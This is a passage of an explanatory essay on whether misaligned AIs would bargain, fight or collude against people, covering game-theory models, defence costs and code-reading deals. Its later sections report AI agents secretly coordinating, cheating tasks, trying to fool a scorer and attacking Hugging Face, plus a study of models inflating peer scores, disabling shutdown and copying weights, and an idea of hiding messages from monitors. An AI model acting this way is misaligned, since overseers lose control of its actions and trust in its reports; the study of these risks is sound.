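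For example, if people had a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each side could expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the resources from fighting. People would accept any deal that gave them at least 40%, and the AIs would accept any deal that gave people at most 60%. If people's chance of winning is p and war would destroy a share d of the resources, the possible deals give people between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The width of this range is always d.

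| People's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | People's share under a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 30% | 20% | 24% to 44% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% to 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% to 2% |

So a peaceful deal is always possible in this model, but it may leave people with little. A 1% share might make everyone rich if the economy became vastly larger, but 1% of the world's farmland would feed very few people. Goldstein also limits the theory to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. It doesn't apply, he writes, to "humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses almost nothing in a conflict when the difference in power is extreme.

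Rivalry among AIs might help people by making it riskier for any one AI to attack them. An AI that could defeat people while losing only 1% of its resources might still hesitate if a rival would take advantage of the war. If the danger from that rival made war as bad for the AI as losing 20% of the resources, people with a 1% chance of winning could get a deal worth up to about 21% of them. Siam benefited from a similar rivalry between Britain and France. But if the AI expects a rival to seize people's resources first, rivalry gives it more reason to attack.

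Wars happen even though they destroy resources, and Goldstein thinks two of the usual reasons are especially likely to apply to AIs and people. One is disagreement about who would win. Suppose people put their chance of winning at 60%, the AIs put theirs at 70%, and war would destroy 20% of the resources. To settle peacefully, people would demand at least 48% of the resources and the AIs at least 56%. These demands add up to 104%, so no division would satisfy both sides.

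Such disagreement is plausible because no war of this kind has ever happened and test scores don't show who would win one. Each side might also bluff. Goldstein expects many people to be overconfident. Someone who believes that AIs can only be obedient tools will put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no need to bargain.

The other reason is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, particularly when one is growing stronger. Suppose they divide the same amount of resources now and again in ten years. People have an 80% chance of winning a war now but only 20% in ten years, and a war destroys a tenth of the resources each time they are divided. If people fight now, they can expect 72% in both periods, or 1.44 in total. If they accept peace, even if the AIs give them everything now, they can expect at most 28% later, for a total of 1.28. People would therefore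 do better to attack, even though a deal that the AIs could be trusted to keep would leave both sides better off than war.

Historians have explained real wars in this way. Goldstein mentions the argument that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. He also mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He thinks sudden jumps in AI ability would be more dangerous than steady growth, because steady growth gives both sides time to renegotiate. Some compromises would themselves shift power. For example, an AI that agreed to let people install an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

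Goldstein adds that a war between AIs and people would be hard to limit. Human enemies can spare each other's cities and civilians because both sides have them. An AI might have neither, and its data centres might be inside human cities. In his example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and an unlimited one 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Both sides would prefer the limited war, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect.

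All this concerns deliberate conflict over how to divide something. An AI that is indifferent to people and uses up their water might never treat them as a party to bargain with. If there are many AIs, people would need a deal with all of them, or with enough of them to stop the rest.

### Making peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that people and misaligned AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace. They propose making peace more valuable by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the legal protection some animals have, would have little effect by itself.

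To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that each side gets 3 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is then better whether the opponent is peaceful (4 rather than 3) or hostile (1 rather than 0), so both sides attack and each gets 1.

Now suppose that AIs can own property and enforce contracts, and that trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, so each gets 5 if neither attacks. A side that expects peace will keep it, because it would get only 4 by attacking. But a side that expects an attack will do better to attack too, which gets it 1 instead of 0. The rights therefore make a lasting peace possible but don't guarantee it, because each side still needs a reason to trust the other.

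The trade also has to continue. Salib argues that it could, even if AIs can do everything better than people, because of comparative advantage, the principle that trade depends on what each party gives up to do a job. He imagines an AI that wants to find prime numbers and has a limited supply of chips. If the AI used a chip to control a robot that maintains its servers, it couldn't use that chip to find primes. It might prefer to have people do the maintenance in exchange for something that they value and that takes few of its resources to provide, such as a vaccine.

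Suppose an AI can use one chip to either find 100 primes a day or maintain ten servers, and a person can maintain two. The AI would have to give up 20 primes to do the person's daily work itself, so it gains by hiring the person for anything less than that. If a better robot later lets one chip maintain 1,000 servers, the AI would give up only a fifth of a prime to do the same work, and it won't pay the person more than that. Both sides would still gain at some wage, but that wage might not buy enough food to live on. Similarly, the number of horses in America collapsed even though horses could still pull carts.

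One critic of the proposal added that AIs could copy a worker whenever they needed another, so a shortage of machine labour might not last. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer than many people assume, though they don't claim it would protect people for ever. Salib compares the AIs to the United States and people to South Korea, which became rich by trading with a much richer country. He accepts that people might be doomed if covering the Earth with solar panels were by far the cheapest way for AIs to get the power they needed.

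The proposal also protects people best from AIs that trade with them. A system with no human customers or workers would lose nothing by cutting ties with people. Rivalry makes this harder to fix, because a company of AIs that employed people at high wages could lose out to one that didn't.

### Friendly defenders and frightened rivals

The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of its book *Gaming the Future*, takes the US Constitution as a model for a world with many AIs. The framers gave institutions conflicting aims and limited powers so that each would restrain the others, rather than trying to find leaders with perfect values. The chapter argues that people could add AIs to such a system without first agreeing on the right goals for them, and that an AI's wish for more resources would do no harm if it could get them only through voluntary exchange.

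Rivalry among AI systems would protect people only if every AI remained a small player. The Foresight Institute chapter points out that an AI that depends on many others has an interest in the rules that let it work with them, but those rules may fail if one AI grows nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. The rules would also have to cover harms that people haven't agreed to, such as a well running dry because of a neighbour's pump.

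In *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a 2025 post on his blog, Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger compares artificial superintelligences (ASIs) to states with nuclear weapons. Each might refrain from trying to dominate for fear that the others could destroy it. Even ASIs that cared nothing for people might therefore stay inconspicuous and avoid gathering too many resources. Wenger acknowledges that they might also join forces against humanity.

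Deterrence among rival AIs could prevent one of them from taking over the world, which would be a considerable benefit, but it is less useful against smaller harms. A rival would punish an AI for threatening the rival itself, but might not punish it for poisoning a river that only people drink from. Limiting the size of each system also doesn't limit their combined size. And an AI that hides from its rivals will probably be hard for human regulators to find as well.

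Friendly AIs would have a reason to protect the river. Boudry expects well-behaved AIs to contain uncontrolled ones, much as Altman did. This hope requires the defenders to be trustworthy and to have enough resources, but it doesn't require misaligned AIs to restrain each other. If stopping an attack takes k times the resources needed to launch it, defenders need k times the attackers' resources. Defenders with 95% of all AI resources have 19 times as much as the rest, so they could stop every attack if k were 10, but not if it were 100.

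Defence takes a lot of resources partly because the defender doesn't choose where the attack comes from. An AI guarding a house can't just watch the front door, since an attacker might cut off the electricity or damage the AI's computer from a distance. If the house and garden fit in a circle with a radius of 10 metres and a weapon has a range of 10 kilometres, the AI has to watch an area a million times larger than the one it protects. Distance hardly limits a virus or a computer attack, so the AI might have to watch the whole world to guard against one.

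A perfectly reliable defender would need something close to world domination if it had to control what it watched as well as watch it. Several such defenders, each protecting different people, would need power over the same places and might come into conflict. Their defence could then end the balance among AIs that it was meant to preserve.

The Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, an earlier chapter of the book, proposes a "multipolar active shield" to avoid this. Sensors everywhere would monitor for dangerous uses of technology, and their recordings would stay encrypted unless they met criteria everyone had agreed on in advance. Robots would stop any attack the sensors detected. The system's many parts would be separately controlled, and they would monitor one another and combine against any part that went rogue.

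According to the chapter, detecting a weapon made of molecules might take "almost unimaginable surveillance levels". If one country seemed about to deploy a shield by itself, others might attack first because they feared how that country would use it. The Foresight Institute also fears that the shield could turn out to be a permanent military takeover. Rivalry alone wouldn't produce the shield, because its parts have to coordinate by agreeing on the rules and acting together against an offender.

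### Attack and defence in computing and biology

The cost of defending people depends on the kind of attack. In computing, attackers and defenders can use the same AI tools to look for software flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, an American military research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. Newer systems have since overtaken those used on both sides.

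A defender who owns the software can search it for flaws before releasing it. A single repair can protect every copy, but only once people install it. Microsoft released a repair for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, disrupting hospitals across England. An AI attacker that could turn a published repair into an attack within minutes would make such delays much more dangerous.

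In a few cases, defenders can do better than search for flaws. The Foresight Institute chapter mentions seL4, a small core for an operating system. Its designers proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires, so even a cleverer attacker couldn't find a place where it doesn't. But the proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and it didn't cover faulty hardware or a user who gives away a password. If AI made such proofs much easier to produce, computing could come to favour defenders far more than it does now.

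Biology looks worse for the defender, because nobody can send a repair to every human body overnight. The Foresight Institute chapter describes experiments from 2011 in which two laboratories produced bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Defence is slower and costs far more. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but nobody in Europe or America received a vaccine outside trials until December. By then, more than 1.5 million people had died of the disease.

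Making a pathogen still takes laboratory skill, and neither experiment shows that an AI could cause a pandemic by itself. But deterrence among AIs would be weakest against biological attacks because, as Goldstein notes, biological weapons might not harm an AI. Rival AIs would have a strong reason to stop an attack on their computers but not a biological attack on people, at least once they no longer needed people to run their machines.

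People can still limit the supplies an attacker needs. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, and found that many of the new versions got past the screening. Software companies then improved their programs, which caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. This screening works the same way whether an order comes from one AI or an alliance of them. But it was still largely voluntary when the study appeared, so a buyer turned away by one company could try another.

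## How readily AI systems would coordinate

Misaligned AI systems might not need an alliance to harm people, but they might form one anyway, and it could do things that no member could do alone. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to form such alliances, and gives his reasons in points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of obstacles to surviving advanced AI.

Point 34 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" is that people couldn't take part in deals between superintelligences, because people can't reason reliably about such systems' code. If there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, he thinks the natural outcome would be for them to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

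Point 35 is about plans to play AIs off against each other. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while a second AI, which people use to check the designs, secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, both AIs do better by deceiving people. Alternatively, the designer could hide the code for a new superintelligence in its design, written so that the checker can see it would divide the universe between the two AIs.

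Two AIs don't have to like each other or want the same thing to coordinate, but each has to be able to make a promise that the other can check. Several writers have suggested how that might work.

### Merging into one successor

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, suggested that AIs could coordinate much more easily than people by merging. Two AIs would together build a successor whose goal combined theirs, check that they had built it correctly, and hand over everything they controlled to it. Neither would have to trust the other afterwards, because the successor would make all the decisions.

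If an AI that wants paperclips and an equally powerful AI that wants staples fought over the world's 100 units of steel, and the war destroyed a fifth of it, each could expect 40 units, as in Goldstein's model. A successor AI that used half the steel for each goal would be worth 50 units to each of them.

Writing the successor's goal takes some care. The two AIs could use a weighted sum of their original goals, but if each cares only about the quantity of steel devoted to its goal, the successor will devote all of it to whichever goal has the greater weight. With equal weights, the successor will be indifferent to how the steel is divided, so the AIs would have to specify the split themselves or toss a coin for all of it. A weighted sum works better if each extra unit of steel is worth less to the AIs than the last. For example, if each AI values its steel at the square root of the amount,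 equal weights produce an equal split, and a weight of 0.6 on paperclips gives them about 69% of the steel.

To merge into a single successor, each AI has to know exactly what it wants and confirm that the successor wants it too. This is the alignment problem that developers face now, and Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, expects superintelligences to solve it. People who hadn't solved it couldn't check the successor, so they couldn't safely join the merger. Ruthenis acknowledges that each AI might try to sabotage the merger in its own favour, but notes that even humans keep some treaties.

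Timing is also a problem. Ruthenis doesn't expect the AIs to build a successor while people are still in charge, so they would first have to defeat humanity together, relying on one another's promises to merge later. Until they merged, they would still need the trust that merging is supposed to make unnecessary.

Present-day AI systems couldn't merge in this way. They are neural networks, and nobody knows how to read a network's goals reliably from its weights. A network has no special ability to read another network's goals, and it may not be able to read its own. More capable systems might learn how. If people learned first, they could use the same methods to identify misaligned systems.

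### Agreements between programs

AIs might be able to make a deal without merging if they could read each other's code. The standard illustration is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used to illustrate Salib and Goldstein's argument, the players get 3 each if both cooperate, but a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls this an open-source game. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could allow cooperation even in a single round. One such program, which we can call Matcher, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

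| Your program | Rival's program | Your payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | Matcher | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | Matcher | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | Matcher | 0 | 4 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1 | 1 |

If your rival submits Matcher, you get 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 with anything else, and the same is true for your rival. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that players can reproduce a stable outcome of the ordinary game by submitting programs that ignore each other.

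Matcher is also fragile, because an extra space in one copy would make both defect. Programs that try to prove things about each other are more flexible, but their behaviour can be surprising. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that some designs cooperate with each other when one would expect them to defect, and others defect when one would expect them to cooperate.

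If two programs each defect unless they can prove that the other will cooperate, both will cooperate, given enough time to search for a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if you can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", you can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, which both programs find. By the same reasoning, two programs with the friendlier-sounding rule of cooperating unless they can prove that the other will defect will both defect.

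These programs are a few lines long, whereas a neural network is enormous and hard to interpret. Two networks could still each hand a decision over to a short program that both can read, much as a house buyer and seller use escrow. This would bind them only in matters the program controls. It could release a payment, but it couldn't guarantee that neither network was building weapons elsewhere. People can read short programs too, so they could make the same kind of deal.

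Copies of one model could use something like Matcher by checking that their weights were identical, without understanding what the weights meant. Copies with identical weights might still behave differently if they had different instructions or memories.

### Reasoning as copies do

Copies of an AI system might not need to inspect anything to coordinate. If you played the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, in an identical room and with no way to communicate, whatever reasoning led you to a choice would lead your copy to the same one. You would either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, which seems a good reason to cooperate.

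Not everyone accepts this. Under *causal decision theory*, you should consider only what your choice causes, and your choice doesn't cause your copy's. If the chance that your copy cooperates is c, cooperating gets you 3c on average and defecting gets you 4c + (1 − c), or 3c + 1, so defecting is always better by 1. On the rival view, you should consider that your choice and your copy's are linked. If q is the chance that the other player does the same as you, cooperating gets you 3q on average and defecting gets you q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q, so cooperating is better whenever q is more than two-thirds.

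Yudkowsky helped develop a version of the second view, *logical decision theory*, in which you choose as if you were deciding what every copy of your reasoning will do. Ruthenis applies it to AIs that different developers built separately. He argues that superintelligences would think more and more alike, because reasoning can go wrong in many ways but there is only one truth to find. Each could work out what the others would do and join a conspiracy without discussing it. People would be left out because they couldn't predict the AIs, and the AIs couldn't predict them in the way they predict each other.

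AI systems could all reason well and still make different choices. Two chess grandmasters may predict each other's moves very accurately, but each uses those predictions to try to win. Ruthenis answers that an AI planning to betray the others would realise that they had all reached the same plan, so the deal would collapse and leave everyone worse off. This argument works only if all the AIs regard their choices as linked. An AI that followed causal decision theory would defect even if it predicted the others perfectly.

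AI systems that cooperate without communicating also have to settle on the same terms. Two equally powerful AIs might both think of an even split, which is a focal point, like noon at Grand Central for people who must meet in New York but can't arrange a time or place. If one AI had ten times as many chips as the other, it is less obvious what split it would consider fair. Even copies of the same model don't always cooperate. In one simulation, five copies that shared a lake fished it until it was empty.

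### Offers that people can't match

Ruthenis considers these arguments plausible but unnecessary. He argues instead that powerful parties can exchange offers with each other much faster than with the weak, so their deals favour the powerful.

He imagines a tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other in return for protection. The offer is a reasonable one, but the nations' representatives meet many times before they next see him. One nation hints at his offer to gain an advantage in some other negotiation. The second works out what he is planning and makes a better offer, and the two agree to divide the territory. (The real colonial powers did sometimes divide land this way, as their conference in Berlin showed.)

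The difference in speed would be far greater with AIs. If people met an AI's representatives once a week and two AIs exchanged one offer per second, the AIs would make about 600,000 offers between meetings. An AI considering a human offer would have plenty of time to receive a better one from another AI.

This explains well why people might get poor terms, but not what would make the AIs keep their promises to each other. Governments at war have often been able to communicate quickly and still couldn't agree on peace because they didn't trust each other. People might also be able to offer an AI something that a rival AI couldn't, such as permission to keep running, as long as people owned the machines.

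People could also monitor or slow down communication between AIs. Ruthenis expects superintelligences to get around this by hiding messages in ordinary text, for example in slightly odd phrasing. People might reward other AIs for finding these messages, but he suggests that the first message an AI found might persuade it to change sides.

### Systems with little to conspire about

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can avoid most of this coordination by choosing what kinds of systems to build. In 2022 he argued that developers could safely use many highly capable systems if those systems differed in design and knowledge and worked on separate, limited tasks. For example, one system might propose a bridge design, another might check it for faults, and neither would remember the job afterwards. The systems would have few chances, and no obvious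 reason, to make a deal with each other.

Drexler objects to picturing every highly intelligent system as a mind with plans for the universe, because a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without pursuing anything beyond it. He also complained that people were dismissing promising safety methods by citing how clever the AIs would be, when they needed "something like a theorem" to rule those methods out.

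Yudkowsky replied that no formal proof was likely. He wrote that it would take a certain hubris to think you could get twenty entities much smarter than you to betray each other when they could all do better by cooperating. He accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to prevent a disaster when stronger ones arrived six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could help design defences, which people could build while they still controlled nearly all the world's physical resources.

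Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree partly about which systems will exist. Drexler's plan works only if developers choose limited systems, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents that remember past work and handle long projects. But Yudkowsky's scenario of twenty superintelligences begins after every stage at which people might have limited them.

A conspiracy of twenty AIs could also fail because one of them informs on the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking part in a successful takeover is worth 100 to each AI, that people reward an informer with something worth 10, and that they switch off everyone else in the plot. An AI should keep quiet if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that all 19 others will. If it treats their choices as independent, it must be at least 89% confident that each one will keep quiet. Raising the reward to 50 would raise the required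 confidence to 96%. Copies of one model could be much more confident in each other than that, which is a reason to use a mixture of designs, as Drexler favours.

Some AIs might not be tempted by a takeover. A commenter replying to Ruthenis argued that AIs partly aligned with people would naturally ally around that shared concern, and that thoroughly misaligned AIs would form their own coalition in response. He compared the two coalitions to the democratic Allies and the Axis powers in the Second World War. The comparison supports the modest point that AIs wouldn't necessarily all side against humans, although the Allies weren't all democracies, since Stalin's Soviet Union joined them after Germany invaded it. The hope depends on enough powerful systems caring about people, as Altman's did.

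Matthew Barnett objects that AIs' ability to coordinate would probably grow gradually, with some AIs better at it than others. He argues that if AIs were slowly merging into larger agents, people would notice and could respond before the harm became extreme. He thinks people will hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so people don't have to solve the problem of flawless cooperation among superintelligences first. One critic replied that gradual growth could still end with the AIs acting as a single agent. That is true, but it doesn't answer Barnett's claim that people would have time to act, which depends on whether they notice the early stages and are willing to make the sacrifices needed to stop them.

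### Rivals that strike too early

The blogger titotal argues that rivalry would make misaligned AIs attack before they were ready. He accepts, for the sake of argument, the common assumption that each such AI would want to remake the whole universe. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would then be as dangerous to an AI that wanted to make staples as it would be to people. Even a new version of the same AI might be an enemy of the old one if its developers had changed its goal slightly.

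An AI that waits grows stronger, but more rivals appear in the meantime. In his model, its chance of final success is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs that would then fight for control. If the chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half each year, the AI does best to wait seven years. By then it is sure to defeat humanity and has about a 6% chance of beating its rivals too. If instead the chance of defeating humanity grows by half each year and the number of AIs doubles, the AI's chance of final success falls every year. It then does best to attack at once, even with only a 1% chance of success.

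The AIs could avoid this by joining forces, but titotal expects their alliances to be unstable. In his example, if two AIs both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one attacks first, its chance rises to 51% and the other's falls to 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. However, the result depends on the one-point advantage of attacking first. If attacking first gave a 49% chance, two AIs that trusted each other would both wait.

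He also expects the weaker AIs to help people stop whichever AI seemed about to win. He thinks people would see many failed attacks and many AIs informing on each other, so a quiet conspiracy lasting years would be unlikely.

His model is least convincing for AIs that would settle for a share. Two AIs that each preferred half the universe to a small chance of all of it would have good reason to make a deal. A failed attack by a single AI could also kill thousands of people. And small chances of success add up over many independent attempts, unless people improve their defences along the way, as titotal expects them to.

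### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents coordinated without permission. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them found a way to exchange messages and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

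*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

The first post on the board came from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible, as perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were, and asked whether others had any ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. They soon learned how to produce the right answer to any task by cheating. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

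The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about this scorer. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 had mentioned wanting such information and 21 had mentioned helping their peers or the group. The agents were mistaken about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't read those records, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

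The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent with a large budget took over the first agent's notes and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Agents also claimed ownership of shared tools, asked others to hold off, and vetoed plans.

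Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that were almost out of budget and pressed them to volunteer. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, another told it that it had nothing to lose and that the results could save hundreds. The first agent then seems to have run the experiment.

The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began using digital signatures. A signature can show which agent sent a message, but not whether that agent intends to do what it promised.

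Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One carried on, reasoning that the task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it". One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a researcher because it would have been manipulative. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

This was coordination by the test of the two keys, because agents accepted assignments and timed their actions according to what they expected others to do. They made their agreements through ordinary written messages, without merging or proving anything about each other's code. That fits Ruthenis's argument about fast communication better than it fits the more exotic arguments.

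The attack is much weaker evidence about AIs with opposed goals. About 95% of the agents ran on a single internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had the same kind of task and the same goal, a passing score, and one agent's success took nothing away from another's. The paperclip and staple AIs, by contrast, would have to agree on who got the steel. Some of the apparent sacrifices also involved giving up little, because the volunteers often believed they had already failed. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers, but the investigators did not examine that possibility.

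Wijk and colleagues also warn that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, because there was far too much material to read themselves. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. It was also one of the two models involved, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

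The incident gives some support to both Drexler and his critics. The agents had a shared purpose, a way to communicate and, in many cases, days to work, all of which Drexler's approach would restrict. But OpenAI had tried to keep them apart and failed. Barnett's prediction that people would notice the early stages was partly right. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system they were using, erasing their messages, but by the end of 8 July agents in the new tests had set up two more boards.

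### Models that protect other models

Researchers have also studied whether an AI will protect other AIs from people, which matters for any plan in which one AI monitors another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, a model had to grade another AI's work, knowing that a low score would lead to the other AI being shut down. In another, it had to delete files from a server that held the other AI's weights.

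Every model sometimes protected the other AI. They inflated its scores, disabled shutdown settings, behaved differently when they thought nobody was watching, or copied its weights to another server. The highest rate of such behaviour in any condition was 99%. Models were more protective of AIs that had cooperated with them, but they also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the instructions never mentioned protecting the other AI. The models learned about their past dealings with it from documents they came across during the task.

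The presence of another AI also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when the scenario included another AI and rarely did so otherwise, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group behind the study.

The reason for this behaviour is much less clear. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might be imitating human behaviour in their training data, have a general aversion to harming other agents, or feel something like "AI solidarity". Berkeley RDI stresses that *peer-preservation* describes the behaviour and doesn't imply genuine intent.

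Later experiments count against the idea that the models protect other AIs out of solidarity. Researchers repeated parts of the study with five of the models and found the same general pattern, although Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When they replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the four models they tested protected the human about as often as the AI. In one model family, larger models generally showed less of the behaviour than smaller ones.

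The 99% figure is also a maximum from artificial scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often a monitor in real use would cover for another AI. Another language model judged whether scores were inflated, which adds some uncertainty. And a model that saves a file it was instructed to delete may just be reluctant to destroy something valuable.

The models protected other AIs without any agreement or joint plan, and the AI facing shutdown neither asked for help nor promised anything in return. But a monitor that inflates scores because it is too lenient still leaves people without a reliable check. Anyone using one AI to monitor another would have to test for leniency as well as conspiracy. Making the two AIs rivals wouldn't necessarily prevent leniency, since the models gave even uncooperative AIs some protection.
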